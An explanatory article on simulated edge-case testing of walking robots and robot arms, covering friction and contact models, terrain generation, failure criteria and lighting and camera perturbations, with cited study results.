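# Edge-case testing of robots in simulation: uneven ground, changing light and slippery surfaces

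## What counts as an edge case, and how a simulated test runs

Developers use edge-case testing in simulation to find a robot's failures before it goes to work. They run its control software in a simulated world, set the ground, friction and light to rare or extreme values, and record when the robot falls, drops something or gets stuck. Walking robots and robot arms are both embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act through a body. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV locates the danger in the "tails", which are rare combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings that have severe consequences.

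Fauna Robotics, which Amazon now owns, had a robot that could walk on almost every surface until an extremely high-friction, textured carpet tripped it up. The carpet had too much grip, whereas most people would have worried about slippery floors. The team then bought a bunch of carpets, the company's chief technology officer said on a panel reported by the robotics publication Understanding Robots. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the state of autonomous robots for the research organisation Epoch AI, warn more generally that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment.

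The software under test is called a policy or controller. It is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Some policies for walking robots take in little more than joint angles and body tilt. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Butter-Bench* (2025) reports that Figure and Google DeepMind use a general language model to plan the steps and such a policy to carry them out. General chat models have recently begun to steer some robots themselves, but Anthropic found that today's frontier models cannot control a humanoid without a policy trained beforehand.

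### Rare, impossible and out of bounds

In an invented example, a four-legged inspection robot walks up a 5-metre factory ramp once a night. Someone has hosed the floor, most of the lamps are off, and a cable cover lies across its path. The ramp has a 7% grade, so it rises 7 cm for every metre forward. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025) gives "transitional ramp in factories" as its example of grades from 4% to 7%.

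The height of the bump, the brightness, and the friction coefficient between foot and floor change from night to night. The friction coefficient, written mu, is the largest sideways force a contact can bear without slipping, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. Each is a scenario parameter, a number or choice that defines part of the test conditions. A scenario consists of the settings for all three parameters and whatever else the simulator needs, such as the robot's starting pose.

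*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "the robot climbs a wet ramp in dim light". A logical scenario gives every parameter a range and a distribution. A concrete scenario, the only kind a simulator can run, gives every parameter one value.

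Whether a concrete scenario is a fair test depends on the robot's operating conditions, which are the range of places, surfaces, light and tasks its maker declares it should work in. Car engineers call this range the operational design domain. The standard ISO 34503 divides it into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how other researchers adapted the idea to ships.

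Declarations for walking robots can be much less precise. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, a guide to mounting a scanning device on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees, a limit a tester can copy into a simulator. But it rules out "slippery surfaces" without giving a friction value, and it lists grass both among the environments to avoid and among the acceptable surfaces. Rainbow Robotics' *operating environment requirements* warn that the robot may fall on steep slopes, rough terrain or slippery surfaces. Someone has to choose a friction value for "slippery" before a test can run, and that choice determines which falls count against the robot.

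The invented robot's declared ranges are bumps of 0 to 30 mm, mu from 0.2 to 1.0, and brightness from 5 to 500 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface).

| Situation on the ramp | Bump | mu | Light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, lamps on | 5 mm | 0.7 | 300 lux | ordinary |
| Wet floor, cable cover, most lamps off | 25 mm | 0.25 | 10 lux | edge case |
| Ice | 5 mm | 0.1 | 300 lux | outside the operating conditions |
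| Film of oil | 5 mm | 0.05 | 300 lux | outside them, and nothing that relies on friction can climb it |
| Bump overlapping a foot at the start | 25 mm | 0.7 | 300 lux | impossible, though every number is in range |

No walking robot can handle the oil film, because a foot on a 7% grade slides unless the friction coefficient, mu, is at least 0.07. The overlapping bump is a mistake in the scene. A simulator may resolve the overlap by throwing the robot into the air, and a careless tester would then blame the policy for the fall.

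Writers disagree about what makes an edge case. Hodge and colleagues define it as a statistical outlier that is rare in normal operation and lies on the boundary of the operating conditions. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines it as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention. It also reports a proposal to reserve "edge case" for a single parameter at its limit and "corner case" for a rare combination of normal values, but finds that writers often use the terms interchangeably. The distinction matters little for the ramp, where a mu of 0.25 is close to its limit by itself, and water, darkness and a bump may seldom coincide even at moderate values.

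*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) quotes one definition under which a rare condition comes up often enough, across all the deployed machines, to be a problem. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 is wet, dark and bumpy. A robot that climbs the ramp once a night would meet those conditions about once in three years, while a fleet of 500 such robots would meet them every other night on average.

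A scenario counts as an edge case because its conditions are rare, whether or not the robot fails. A good robot gets through most of its edge cases, and Hodge and colleagues point out that a typical scenario can also be hazardous.

### One test from start to finish

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a test case as having four parts: the state before the test, the input, the expected outcome, and the state afterwards. For the ramp, the test program first selects specific values, say a 25 mm bump, a friction coefficient of 0.25 and 10 lux of light. It then builds the scene by laying out the ramp and bump as solid surfaces, assigning the friction value to the contact between foot and floor, setting the lamps, and placing a model of the robot, with its masses and joints, at the bottom of the ramp.

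Then a loop starts. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, give the details for a real four-legged robot, the A1 from the Chinese maker Unitree. At each step their policy receives 30 numbers: the positions and velocities of 12 joints, the sideways and forward tilt of the body, and a yes or no for each foot touching the ground. It returns 12 target joint angles. A simple rule converts each target into a motor torque,

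torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint velocity,

where K_p and K_d are fixed stiffness and damping settings. The physics engine works out the forces at the feet, including whether a foot slips, and moves the robot forward by a small slice of time. The simulated sensors then produce new readings and the loop repeats. A policy with a camera would also receive a rendered image, and this is where brightness enters. Kumar and colleagues' policy had no camera, so dimming the ramp would not have changed its behaviour at all.

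An episode is one run from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The A1 policy acts 100 times a second. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 50 actions a second and training episodes of 10 to 40 seconds, or 500 to 2,000 decisions per episode.

A simulated test needs an automatic rule for judging how the episode ended, which roboticists may call a failure criterion and software testers call an oracle. In Kumar and colleagues' simulator, an episode stops early if the body drops below 0.28 m, rolls sideways by more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) or pitches forward or back by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees). These limits don't suit every scenario. If the rule measures pitch against the horizontal, a robot standing squarely on a 25% ramp, which slopes at 14 degrees, exceeds the limit, and the test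 would wrongly record a fall.

A robot can also fail without falling. When Kumar and colleagues loaded the real robot with more than 8 kg and switched off the part of the software that adapts to new conditions, it rarely fell, because it failed to move. A test that checks only for falls would pass that robot. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) instead counts a terrain as passed when the robot reaches a target position. For the invented robot, the rule might be that it must reach the top within 20 seconds with only its feet touching the ground.

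Finally, the program stores the scenario, the outcome and a measure of performance, such as the distance covered or the time before a fall, and starts the next scenario. With the exact settings saved, including any random seed, a developer can replay a failure and look for its cause. The test suite in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability* has flat ground plus waves, slopes, stairs and obstacles at ten difficulty levels each, which gives 41 terrain settings before anyone varies friction or payload.

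### Varying conditions to train, and varying them to test

Developers also vary the same settings earlier, during training. A walking policy typically learns by trial and error over a huge number of simulated steps, and if every step took place on the same floor, the policy would depend on the quirks of that floor. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which changes the simulator's settings at random so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. *BarlowWalk* (2025), for example, draws ground friction, motor power, the robot's centre of mass and pushes to its torso uniformly from preset ranges.

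Developers can use the same software for training and testing. The terrain generator in *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) picks a class of terrain, such as waves, stepping stones or a slippery floor labelled "flat oil", and then draws the parameters within that class. In training, the results change the policy, while in a test the policy stays fixed so that the developer can find where it fails.

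When training and testing share a generator, it is easy to test a policy only on the ranges it trained on, which may be too narrow. *RPL* (2026) trained a humanoid with friction between 0.5 and 1.25. Testing the ramp robot on that range would leave out every floor with mu from 0.2 to 0.5, the range that contains the wet floors. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained with friction from 0.5 to 1.2, then switched off all randomization for evaluation and fixed friction at the midpoint, 0.85. This is a reasonable way to compare designs under equal conditions, but it does not test any edge cases of friction.

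A wide range is of limited help because drawing from it evenly produces mostly ordinary conditions. If three parameters vary independently and uniformly, all three fall in the worst tenth of their ranges on average once in 1,000 draws. Kumar and colleagues widened the friction range from 0.05–4.5 in training to 0.04–6.0 in testing. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the test floors had more grip than any training floor, and only about one in 600 was more slippery.

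*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests how well policies perform outside their training range on six simple simulated control tasks. Each task had three versions: fixed default settings, settings drawn from a moderate range, and extreme settings outside that range, which the paper likens to edge cases. Policies trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded in 70.6% of episodes when training and testing both used the moderate range, and in 48.4% when tested outside their training settings. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the rates were 39.7% and 10.4%. The gap probably overstates the loss for a policy trained on varied conditions, because two of the three pairings behind the lower figures used policies trained on a single fixed setting.

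Recent walking policies can hold up much better. The humanoid policy in *Watch Your Step* (2026) succeeded in 84.6% of runs on its training terrain and 83.1% on terrain it had not trained on. Although the success rate barely changed, falls rose by more than half, from 3.3% to 5.2%. Such comparisons require developers to keep some conditions out of training. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) reserves rough ground, scattered boxes and slopes of up to 30 degrees for testing.

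Varied training also prepares real robots for some conditions but not others. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a robot whose policy was trained on varied friction but only on level ground moved along an incline in some trials and fell in others. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid using policies trained with domain randomization walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but it fell on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick with the policy from every repeated training run. It crossed the same mat using policies trained with added disturbances to the joint torques.

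### Why the real ramp comes later

Few developers begin by sending a real robot up a wet ramp in dim light, partly because falls break hardware. Boston Dynamics' *Guidelines for Robust Payload Design* tell builders of add-on equipment to expect shocks of up to 180 g, or 180 times the acceleration of gravity, when the robot crashes onto a hard surface. Kumar and colleagues planned five real trials for each method and condition, but to protect the robot they stopped after two when a method failed badly, which left the fewest trials of the failures that a tester most wants to understand.

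Real trials are also slow, because a person usually has to reset the robot and the scene after each one. Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. Ten values for each of the three ramp parameters give 1,000 scenarios, and trying each one once at Pantograph's pace would take more than nine days. Kumar and colleagues' main training run in 2021 simulated 1.2 billion time steps, equal to 139 days of walking at 100 steps a second, in about 24 hours on an ordinary desktop machine.

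Waiting for edge cases to occur in ordinary use would be even slower. If the bad crossing occurs once in 1,000, there is about a 15% chance of seeing at least one in 160 ordinary crossings. Chur and colleagues describe the usual practice as simulation during development and real-world testing for validation.

Simulation shifts much of the work to the person who builds the scene. The roboticist Chris Paxton observes in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that to have a real robot stack blocks, one buys some blocks and drops them in front of it. In a simulator, someone has to set the friction, masses and contacts correctly and write the success criteria. If the physical settings are wrong, the robot behaves differently in simulation than in reality, which is known as the sim-to-real gap. A fall on a simulated ramp may therefore be caused by an error in the simulation.

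## Simulating uneven ground and slippery surfaces

To model the inspection robot on its ramp, a simulator needs the shape of the ground and a rule for calculating the forces when a foot touches it. The shape is easier to get right, because a tester can set the height of a bump to the millimetre. Every practical contact rule is an approximation, and some common ones are inaccurate mainly when a foot slips.

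### The shape of the ground

The simplest way to store terrain is a height map, a grid with one height at each point. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Morisawa and colleagues, 2025) used one to train HRP-5P, a life-sized humanoid. The map covered 10 m by 10 m with a point every 4 cm, or about 63,000 heights. Since each point has only one height, a height map cannot represent the underside of a table or a cable that loops above the floor. It also cannot represent a vertical step. On a 4 cm grid, the front of a 15 cm stair becomes a 75-degree slope.

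A mesh builds the surface from small triangles and can take any shape, but this makes it harder to compute where the foot touches the ground and which way the surface faces there. Getting these right matters most near sharp edges, such as the lip of a stair. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contacts in every test case.

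Rather than draw terrain by hand, a tester can write a rule that computes the height at every point from a few parameters.

| Terrain | Rule for the height | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | rises in proportion to distance | angle |
| Stairs | jumps by a fixed amount at regular distances | step height, step depth |
| Waves | A × sin(2π × distance / L) | amplitude A, wavelength L |
| Stepping stones | level on the stones, with a deep drop between them | stone width, gap |
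| Boxes | each square of a coarse grid gets its own height | box width, greatest height |
| Random noise | each grid point gets a random height, often smoothed afterwards | greatest height, smoothing distance, random seed |

Friction can be a parameter as well. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* models an oily floor as a flat map with a low friction coefficient. Some programs instead evolve terrain until the robot fails, or have a language model write it, but the simulator still receives a shape and a friction value.

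Generating a new map for every episode takes time, so Singh and colleagues made one bumpy map and moved it up and down through a flat floor. The map is completely hidden when it sits 4 cm below the floor. As it rises, the tallest bumps poke through first, and no flat ground remains once it reaches floor level. Ground rising under a foot throws the robot upward, so the team limited this by not moving the map while both feet were down. In a test, it is simpler to set the height before the episode and keep it fixed.

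Testing a policy on bumps taller than those in its training shows how quickly it gets worse. In simulated episodes of at most 10 seconds, the standard HRP-5P policy lasted 9.9 seconds on average with 4 cm bumps, the tallest it had trained on. It lasted 8.9 seconds with 6 cm bumps and 7.0 seconds with 7 cm bumps.

Grip can matter more than the shape of the ground. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies* tested one general policy for a simulated four-legged ANYmal-D robot on a wide range of speed and turning commands. The robot followed 93% of the commands closely enough on ordinary flat ground, 84% on stepping stones, 77% on boxes and 67% on waves. On a flat, oily floor, it followed 47%. With a policy trained only on the oily floor, it followed 78% there. Some commands set a speed of 5 m/s, much faster than an inspection robot needs to go, so a slower test might rank the terrains differently.

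### What happens when a foot touches the ground

Friction comes from microscopic bumps on two surfaces that stick, bend and lock together. As Beker and colleagues explain, nobody can simulate this directly at the scale of a robot. Simulators instead use laws that reproduce the effects of contact by stopping objects from passing through each other and removing energy as they slide.

The non-penetration law has three parts. The gap between foot and ground cannot be negative. The normal force (the force at right angles to the surface) cannot be negative, because the ground can push on the foot but never pull it. At least one of the gap and the normal force is always zero, because the ground can push on the foot only when they touch.

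Coulomb's law then limits the force along the surface:

sideways force ≤ mu × normal force.

Together the laws allow three cases at each point of contact:

- **Lift-off.** The foot is leaving the ground, and both forces are zero.
- **Sticking.** The contact point stays still. The sideways force takes whatever value keeps it still, up to the limit.
- **Sliding.** The contact point moves along the surface. The sideways force equals the limit and points against the motion.

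The forces that the ground can exert on a foot, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone, which is centered on the vertical if the ground is level. A larger friction coefficient mu gives a wider cone. A foot slides only when holding it in place would require a force outside the cone.

Which case applies depends on how the foot moves, which in turn depends on the force. A push at one foot also moves the body and changes the load on the other contacts, so the physics engine has to solve for all the contact forces together at every time step, often a thousand times per simulated second.

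### Standing and walking on a 15-degree ramp

The inspection robot's own ramp slopes at only 4 degrees, so suppose that it has to climb a steeper one, at 15 degrees. Gravity pulls a robot of mass m down the slope with a force of m × g × sin 15° and presses it against the slope with m × g × cos 15°, where g is 9.81 m/s². To stand still, the robot needs

m × g × sin 15° ≤ mu × m × g × cos 15°, which means mu ≥ tan 15° = 0.27.

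The mass cancels, so a heavier robot gets no advantage from its weight.

Walking takes more friction, because the feet also have to speed the body up, slow it down and shift it from side to side. If the body accelerates up the slope at a rate a while it sinks towards the surface at a rate b, the feet need

mu ≥ (g × sin 15° + a) / (g × cos 15° − b).

With a at 1 m/s² and b at zero, the robot needs a mu of 0.37. If the body also accelerates downward at 2 m/s² for a moment, the feet press less hard and the required mu rises to 0.47. On a floor with a mu of 0.3, this robot could stand on the ramp but would slip when walking this way. A policy that takes gentler steps might get up the same ramp, and a test at a mu of 0.3 would show the difference.

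At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the lower end of its declared range, the robot could not stand on a slope steeper than 11 degrees. A program that samples slope and friction independently will therefore produce some ramps as impossible as the oil-covered one, and the tester should discard them or count them separately.

Uneven ground includes slopes, so a robot needs friction to stand on it without slipping. A wave with an amplitude of 5 cm and a wavelength of 1 m is 17 degrees at its steepest, where a foot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.31 to stay in place. Halving the wavelength raises the angle to 32 degrees and the required coefficient to 0.63. Wave amplitude is therefore a poor description of difficulty unless the wavelength and friction coefficient are also given.

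### Shortcuts in the contact law

Beker and colleagues note that no known algorithm solves the contact laws exactly in polynomial time, meaning time that grows manageably with the number of contacts. Simulators therefore solve easier approximations of the problem. To see how these approximations affect the simulated physics, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, rebuilt the main methods in one program and tested them on the same tasks.

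One shortcut replaces the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, because flat sides make the equations simpler. The pyramid's corners stick out, and a sliding contact drifts towards them. Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a simulated cube straight along a floor, and it veered to one side. Grip also depends on direction. If the pyramid's sides are the correct distance from its centre, its corners allow 41% more sideways force than Coulomb's law does. A floor with a nominal mu of 0.25 can then act like one with a mu of 0.35 when the foot slides diagonally, so a robot might pass a slip test because of the way it was facing.

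Another shortcut keeps the round cone but drops a term from the equations, which turns the problem into one that standard optimization methods solve reliably. MuJoCo and Drake, two widely used simulators, take this route. Without the term, an object that slides must also separate slightly from the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues' cube began to bounce as it slid, and it lost energy at the wrong rate. The size of the false gap is

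gap = time step × mu × sliding speed,

so a foot sliding at 1 m/s on a floor with a mu of 0.3 hovers 0.3 mm above it with a time step of 1 millisecond, and 1.5 mm with a step of 5 milliseconds. Whether this is bad enough to matter for robots is still in dispute, according to Le Lidec and colleagues.

The simulator RaiSim corrects the false gap, but as a result its friction force does not always point directly against the motion, and the cube slid faster than it should have.

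MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, partly so that the equations have only one solution. Le Lidec and colleagues see no physical justification for the amount of softness it adds. When they pushed a standing four-legged robot sideways in simulation, the added softness made its feet slide back and forth instead of staying still. Beker and colleagues call a related error creep. It might make a parked robot drift slowly down the 15-degree ramp even with a mu of 0.4, well above the 0.27 needed to hold it in place. A test that measures how far the robot moves while standing would wrongly count this drift as a policy failure.

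Engines must also push overlapping objects apart. Removing a 25 mm overlap within a 1-millisecond step requires a speed of 25 m/s, so a bump placed inside a foot can launch the robot. Two older engines, ODE and Bullet, let the user choose what share of the overlap to remove at each step. Removing half of this overlap in one step still requires 12.5 m/s, so it is safer to check the scene for overlaps before the episode starts.

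Le Lidec and colleagues tested whether these errors average out over a walk, using Solo-12, a small four-legged robot whose controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. On flat ground with a mu of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed, because its feet rarely slipped. They then made the ground bumpy, with a roughness of 10 cm, and lowered mu to 0.3. The speeds under RaiSim's model and the model with the dropped term were soon well away from the speed under the exact law. But the exact law's solver sometimes ran out of iterations on this ground before it found an answer.

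The models agreed in the ordinary scenario but disagreed in the rare one, which complicates edge-case testing. The experiment did not include a real robot, so it cannot show which model was closest to reality. It also used Le Lidec and colleagues' own versions of the RaiSim and Drake methods, which may differ from the originals. Still, a slip that appears under only one contact model is weak evidence against a policy.

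Most modern simulators still drop the term, according to a November 2026 tutorial by Beker and colleagues. The tutorial also sets out a procedure that recovers the exact law by running a simplified solver repeatedly, which takes more computation. A check that needs less computation is to rerun a failed episode with a smaller time step. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the path error caused by the dropped term was proportional to the time step, so a fall that disappears when the step is halved may well be an artefact.

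### Choosing the friction value

Even a perfect contact law needs the right mu. A tester could assign one value to the whole scene, but a real yard may have dry paving, wet tiles and grass within a few metres of each other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QuadVerse*, set friction region by region, using walks by a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 15 kg. Their method has four steps:

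1. Film the place and turn the video into a mesh.
2. Label each part of the mesh as a type of ground, such as grass, gravel or tile.
3. Ask the language model GPT-4 for a friction coefficient for each type, given the robot's weight and its rubber feet.
4. Where the guess is below 0.5, replay the commands from the real walks in simulation with different friction values, and keep the value that brings the simulated path closest to the real one.

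In the last step, the program tries values up to 0.2 above and below the guess, in increments of 0.01. A laser scanner on the robot supplies the real path.

On ground with mixed friction, the simulated robot's position was off by an average of 0.70 m when the whole scene had one friction value. GPT-4's guesses cut the error to 0.20 m, and the replays cut it to 0.12 m. Most of the improvement came from knowing roughly which regions were slippery. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they scored the method on the same walks they used to fit it. If they did, part of the drop from 0.20 to 0.12 m comes from fitting to the test walks. The drop from 0.70 to 0.20 m is unaffected because GPT-4 never saw the walks.

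The limit of 0.5 follows from Coulomb's law. While a foot sticks, the motion determines the sideways force, which stays below the maximum set by mu. A robot that needs a mu of 0.3 to walk will therefore follow the same path whether the floor's mu is 0.6 or 0.9. That path shows only that mu is at least 0.3, so replaying it cannot identify a single best value. Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 from preliminary trials with their robot. A faster gait or a steeper slope would need a higher limit, since feet would slip on floors with more grip.

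The method could miss rare failures. Wet tiles, for example, can look much like dry ones. If GPT-4 gives them a mu of 0.6 and the true value is 0.2, the method never checks the guess, even if the recorded walk contains an obvious slip. A guess of 0.45 would trigger the replays, but they would stop at 0.25, still above the true value. Replaying every region where the real path departs from the simulated one would catch more of these mistakes.

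The order of the corrections matters too. Real motors respond late and have friction of their own, and Chen and colleagues trained a small network to correct for this. Training it on replays over a flat simulated floor reduced the average joint error from 0.127 to 0.064 radians, while training it on the mesh with the adjusted friction reduced the error to 0.043. The network trained on the flat floor had evidently compensated for some effects of the ground as if the motors had caused them. With both corrections and images rendered from the video, a policy trained to walk up to a coloured cone succeeded in 92% of simulated episodes and in 21 of 25 real trials.

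Measured friction describes the place on the day it was filmed, so the edge cases still have to come from somewhere else. The method provides a realistic starting point, from which a tester can lower the friction coefficient (mu) of one region at a time.

Testing a design at many friction values can also change how it is judged. In *When to Waddle*, Gu, Oke and colleagues (2026) simulated a 54 cm two-legged robot in MuJoCo at friction coefficients of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They compared a gait that keeps the torso upright with a penguin-like one that rolls the torso over the standing leg, and tested each with three heights for the centre of mass, making six designs. For each design, they varied the stride frequency, the timing of the hips and three other settings to produce 238,680 gaits. Testing all of these at the four friction values took 5.7 million runs of 13 seconds, or more than two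 years of simulated walking.

Gu and colleagues counted a gait as successful if the robot stayed upright, moved faster than 5 cm/s, faced roughly in its direction of travel, stayed within its motor limits for most of the cycle and never had both feet off the ground. They counted a gait as robust only if gaits with similar stride frequency and hip timing also succeeded, which excludes gaits that worked by luck.

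At a friction coefficient of 0.1, the rolling gait was faster than the upright one and had more successful settings at all three heights. Its advantage shrank as friction rose, and designs with a low centre of mass generally did better on grippier floors. A developer who tested only at 0.7 would have had little reason to choose the rolling gait. The false gap in MuJoCo's contacts is unlikely to explain the result, because with the team's 1-millisecond time step, a foot sliding at 0.1 m/s on the 0.1-friction floor would hover only about 0.01 mm above it.

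On the real robot, with hand-tuned gaits, rolling was again faster on slippery plastic, and the versions with a high centre of mass walked far more slowly on rubber than on the plastic. The slow walking on rubber, like the carpet that tripped Fauna Robotics' robot, is a reason to test high friction as well as low.

### What a single friction number leaves out

The friction coefficient, mu, depends on both surfaces in contact, so the same floor needs a different value for a worn rubber foot than for a new one. Many objects also take more force to start sliding than to keep sliding, so some simulators accept separate values for friction at rest and during sliding. Sanchez-Delgado, Soares and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Locomotion Strategy for Quadruped Rovers*, set the sliding value to 0.85 times the value at rest. With a single value, the simulated foot's grip doesn't drop when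 it starts to slip, so it may recover too easily.

Soft ground changes the timing of a step as well as its grip. The foot sinks, so it meets resistance later than it would on rigid ground, and it may tilt as it sinks. Singh and colleagues imitated this in MuJoCo, whose soft contacts, usually a drawback, are useful here. They varied the time constant, which controls how quickly the ground pushes back, from 0.02 to 0.4 seconds. A policy trained on uneven but rigid ground failed within a few steps on a soft mat in all five real trials. The policy trained on randomly varied softness completed six of nine trials over a mixture of blocks, a gym mattress and foam. One of its three failures was a safety stop that the team later judged too strict.

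Training only at the softest setting was not enough either. The resulting policy crossed the mat but twisted its ankles dangerously on a hard floor, though the team tried this only once on the real robot. They also chose the range of softness by eye, watching how the simulated feet behaved. Such a range can prepare a robot for soft ground in general, but a test at a time constant of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular mattress.

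Sand and gravel flow around a robot's foot, so each step changes the ground that the next one lands on. Chen and colleagues say their rigid mesh may not be good enough for sandy ground and soft soil. Simulating the grains is possible but slow. Sanchez-Delgado and colleagues simulated a 24 kg four-legged robot sliding down ramps on its belly under lunar gravity, first on a rigid surface and then on gravel. The friction coefficient between torso and ground was 0.6 in both cases, but the robot used more energy per metre on gravel at both slopes they compared, 5 and 20 degrees.

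Each gravel run took 24 to 48 hours on a powerful workstation, so 1,000 scenarios would take the same machine at least 2.7 years. The gravel software also couldn't run the robot's controller. It replayed leg movements recorded on the rigid ramp, so the robot couldn't react when the ground gave way. These runs are useful for measuring the rigid model's error, but they can't show whether a policy would recover.

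Wet and icy surfaces are hard to model with a single friction coefficient because Coulomb's friction law has no term for time or temperature. A film of water takes time to squeeze out from under a foot, so grip depends on how hard and how long the foot presses and on the pattern of its sole. Ice gets more slippery as its surface melts.

A tester can imitate some of this by dividing the ramp into patches with different friction, or by changing mu during the episode, much as Singh and colleagues changed the softness about every half second in training. The simulated robot then suddenly loses grip. But placing its foot slowly to let the water escape does not improve its grip, so a policy that has learned to be careful on wet floors scores no better for it.

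## Varying light, camera view and image noise

A policy with a camera can fail on a ramp that has plenty of grip, because it acts on an image of the ramp. A tester can alter that image by changing the scene before the simulator renders the camera's view, or by distorting the rendered image. A policy can pass one of these tests and fail the other, even though testers may call both "bad light".

### Changing the scene or changing the image

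For each pixel, a simple renderer finds the surface that the camera would see there and works out how the lamps light it. For a matt surface and one lamp, the rule is

brightness = surface colour × light colour × cos(angle),

with a separate calculation for red, green and blue. The angle lies between the direction of the lamp and a line at right angles to the surface. A lamp 60 degrees from overhead therefore lights a level floor half as brightly as an equally strong lamp straight above. Under pure red light, a white cable cover looks the same as a red one, and a blue one turns black.

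The direction of the light also affects shadows. If the only lamp lighting the invented robot's ramp shines from 10 degrees above the surface, a 25 mm cable cover casts a shadow 14 cm long. A policy might mistake the shadow for an obstacle. It might also rely on the shadow to find the cover, and then fail when the lamp is overhead.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies four light settings for a simulated robot arm: the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny objects, and whether the arm and objects cast shadows. The colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so scaling them together makes the scene brighter or darker. These numbers are not in lux, so someone testing the ramp robot's declared range of 5 to 500 lux would first have to work out which settings match it, for example by photographing a real ramp.

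If a camera turns by 5 degrees, an object 1 m away shifts in the image as if it had moved 9 cm. A policy that has learned to match positions in the image to positions on the table may then reach 9 cm to one side of the object.

An image distortion alters only the finished image, so it cannot lengthen a shadow or show the far side of a cup. Fei and colleagues apply five distortions that they class as sensor noise. Four are blurs that imitate motion, poor focus, a sudden zoom and textured glass, and the fifth is fog. None adds the random grain that photographers usually call noise.

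The order of operations matters when simulating exposure because a camera caps the brightness it records. Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, and two bright patches would read 300 and 600 without that limit. The camera records both as 255. Halving the brightness of the finished image turns both into about 128, so they still look identical. Halving the exposure reduces the values before they are capped, giving 150 and 255, so the patches look different.

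Dim light also makes real images noisier. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons at 500 lux, its reading varies randomly by about 1%. At 5 lux it collects only 100, and the variation rises to about 10%. The camera may compensate with a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. Darkness, noise and motion blur therefore tend to occur together on a real robot, but in a simulator they are separate settings unless the tester links them.

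Fei and colleagues' settings leave out three other common effects:

- **Glare.** Light from a lamp or window scatters inside the lens and washes out part of the image. A bright highlight on a simulated cup doesn't do this.
- **Flicker.** Many lamps pulse 100 or 120 times a second, so a camera with a short exposure can record bright and dark frames, or bands across one frame.
- **Automatic exposure.** When a robot walks out of a dark corridor, the image may be almost white until the camera adjusts.

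The last two happen over time, so setting the light once at the start of an episode cannot reproduce them. Some testers instead use generative models to repaint the camera images, but they then have to check that each new image still matches the scene.

### Which changes do the most harm

LIBERO-Plus builds on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Fei and colleagues started with LIBERO's 40 evaluation tasks, which come in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They made seven kinds of change:

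1. **Layout:** extra objects, or a target object in a new position.
2. **Camera:** a different distance, position or direction for the camera that views the whole scene.
3. **Starting pose:** different joint angles for the arm.
4. **Language:** a reworded instruction.
5. **Light:** the four settings above.
6. **Background:** different textures on walls, floors or tables.
7. **Image distortion:** blur or fog.

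This gave 14,000 candidate tasks. The team removed those that most models could solve and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. This selection helps the benchmark distinguish between policies, but the average score does not estimate how often a robot would fail in use.

Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models on the candidate tasks. The table shows percentage success rates for six of them. OpenVLA dates from 2024, and OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version from 2025.

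| Model | Unchanged | Light | Camera | Starting pose | Image distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 |

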